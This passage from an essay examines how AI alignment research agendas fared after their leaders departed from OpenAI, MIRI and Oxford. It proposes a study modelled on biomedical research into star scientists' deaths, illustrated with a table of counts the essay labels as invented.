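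*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) cites a former researcher as saying that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term safety of very capable AI had left by August. This is one person's count, and some of those people may have left for ordinary reasons.

Sutskever founded a new company, Safe Superintelligence, while Leike moved to Anthropic. Schulman also moved there but left in early 2025, according to *Pre-IPO Deepdive 2026 Q1*, an online investment report. Anthropic is now testing the idea of automating alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems devise training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced the targeted failures while largely preserving the models' general abilities. Kirchner had worked on Superalignment at OpenAI,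 and the project was part of a fellowship for people entering the field, so he was passing the agenda on to newcomers at a different company.

OpenAI continued to do alignment research after it lost Superalignment, a single team with a deadline and two famous leaders. Arb Research's 2025 review found "no named successor to Superalignment" and no public alignment agenda, but it listed many safety teams, including one called Alignment. At least one former Superalignment researcher, Leo Gao, was still at OpenAI.

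The similarly named mission alignment team was not a replacement. OpenAI created it in September 2024 to promote the company's stated mission, and later disbanded it and moved its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

### Why did insiders take over?

After star life scientists died, their collaborators published less in their fields and outsiders published more. These four alignment cases look different, and the simplest explanation is that the leaders were still alive. Leike could keep working with people he knew, and an outsider who didn't want to compete with him in 2023 had the same reason to stay away in 2025.

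Cost may also matter. Azoulay and colleagues suspected that insiders have an advantage where research needs expensive equipment, but their indirect test on clinical trials did not show one. In AI, that equipment is large numbers of chips and the newest models. Resolution expects AI companies to withhold some of their strongest models from outside groups that lack good security. It gave this as one reason for starting a big organisation, along with the difficulty of funding many small ones. It initially hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million, and at least ten times more if its early work succeeded.

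However, cost cannot be the whole explanation, because agent foundations needs little funding beyond salaries and it also passed to insiders. A shortage of people with the right skills may explain more. Resolution says there are too few experienced researchers to found new organisations, and it does not plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring.

Lack of funding may also keep outsiders from entering the field more than the presence of leading figures does. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs a £27 million fund for alignment research. The first round received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and UK AISI announced 60 grants. This suggests that many people would work on alignment if they were paid to, regardless of who leads the field, although some applicants were surely working in it already and an application doesn't guarantee a finished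 paper.

### A study that could answer the question

Four stories that everyone in the field knows are a poor sample, because departures that changed nothing are easy to forget. A better study could copy the biomedical one in four steps:

1. Take everything a leader published in the two years before leaving, and use software to find other papers and posts with similar wording. These make up the agenda.
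2. Separate the leader's collaborators from outsiders. Colleagues at the same organisation should count as collaborators even without a joint paper, since companies publish only part of their work.
3. Match the agenda with another that kept its leader, had been growing at a similar rate and needed similar amounts of computing power.
4. Compare how much each group published in the two years before and after the departure, leaving out the leaders' own papers, and record where each author worked.

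Arb Research has already collected and shared much of the data the study needs. For its 2025 review, it processed that year's alignment preprints and all posts on the Alignment Forum. But its reviewers listed the agendas after these departures, so the study should define agendas from texts written before them. Otherwise, work that moved away from a leader's approach might be classified under a different agenda.

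The numbers in this table are invented.

| Papers by | Leader left: before | Leader left: after | Leader stayed: before | Leader stayed: after | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborators | 30 | 36 | 30 | 45 | −20% |
| Outsiders | 20 | 66 | 25 | 75 | +10% |
| Everyone | 50 | 102 | 55 | 120 | −6.5% |

Outsiders published 3.3 times as many papers after the leader left, but their output also tripled where the leader stayed, so the estimated effect of the departure is only a 10 percent rise (3.3 / 3.0 = 1.1). Collaborators published 1.2 times as many papers as before, while the comparison group published 1.5 times as many, so collaborators' output was 20 percent lower than if they had kept pace (1.2 / 1.5 = 0.8).

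Suppose that 30 of the collaborators' 36 later papers came from the leader's new organisation and six from the old one. Anyone who counted only papers from the old organisation would see a fall from 30 to six and conclude that the agenda had collapsed, when most of the work had moved to the new organisation.

The study should also separate leaders who changed employers from leaders who changed topics. If eminent people deter outsiders, outsiders should move in when a leader drops a topic, as Christiano largely did with human feedback, but not when the leader takes it to another company. If outsiders' work rose equally in both cases, the cause would have to be something other than the leader's reputation, such as jobs opening up at the old organisation.

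### Obstacles

There are very few departures to study. Even if the invented counts varied only by chance, the true effect on outsiders in that one pair could be anywhere from a fall of 44 percent to a rise of 116 percent. Four such pairs would be enough to reliably detect a rise of about 40 percent or more, but not a smaller one. A 10 percent rise would need around fifty pairs to reach the usual standard of statistical significance, whereas the biomedical study had 452 deaths.

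People may also leave because of the state of their work. Leike's team was short of computing power before he resigned, and MIRI's leaders dropped agent foundations because they had lost hope in it. This is less of a problem for the Oxford closure, since the university made the decision. But the hiring freeze gave staff almost four years' warning, so no single date marks the change.

People who leave cannot always explain why. Christiano has confirmed that he signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement in 2021. Commenters say the agreement included a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI has since told former employees that it will not enforce such terms.

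The field's rapid growth makes it hard to find a fair comparison. ChatGPT appeared less than two years after Amodei and Christiano left OpenAI, and it drew people and money into some kinds of alignment research much faster than others. One large grant, like Resolution's, can transform a small agenda within months. The field is also so small that a departure can affect the comparison group, the agendas that kept their leaders. When Leike joined Anthropic, he strengthened a company whose agendas might otherwise have belonged in that group.

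Unpublished work may be the hardest problem. A researcher who moves from a non-profit to an AI company might do more research than before but publish less of it, and this would appear in the study as a decline. Staff lists and job advertisements could show roughly how many people a company has working on a topic, but not what they have found.

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by studying less famous people. Many MATS mentors, for example, lead small projects and will eventually change jobs. Some will stop for reasons unrelated to their research, such as illness, parental leave or visa trouble. Those interruptions would resemble the sudden deaths in the biomedical study more than any of the famous resignations do, and within a few years there might be enough of them to compare.
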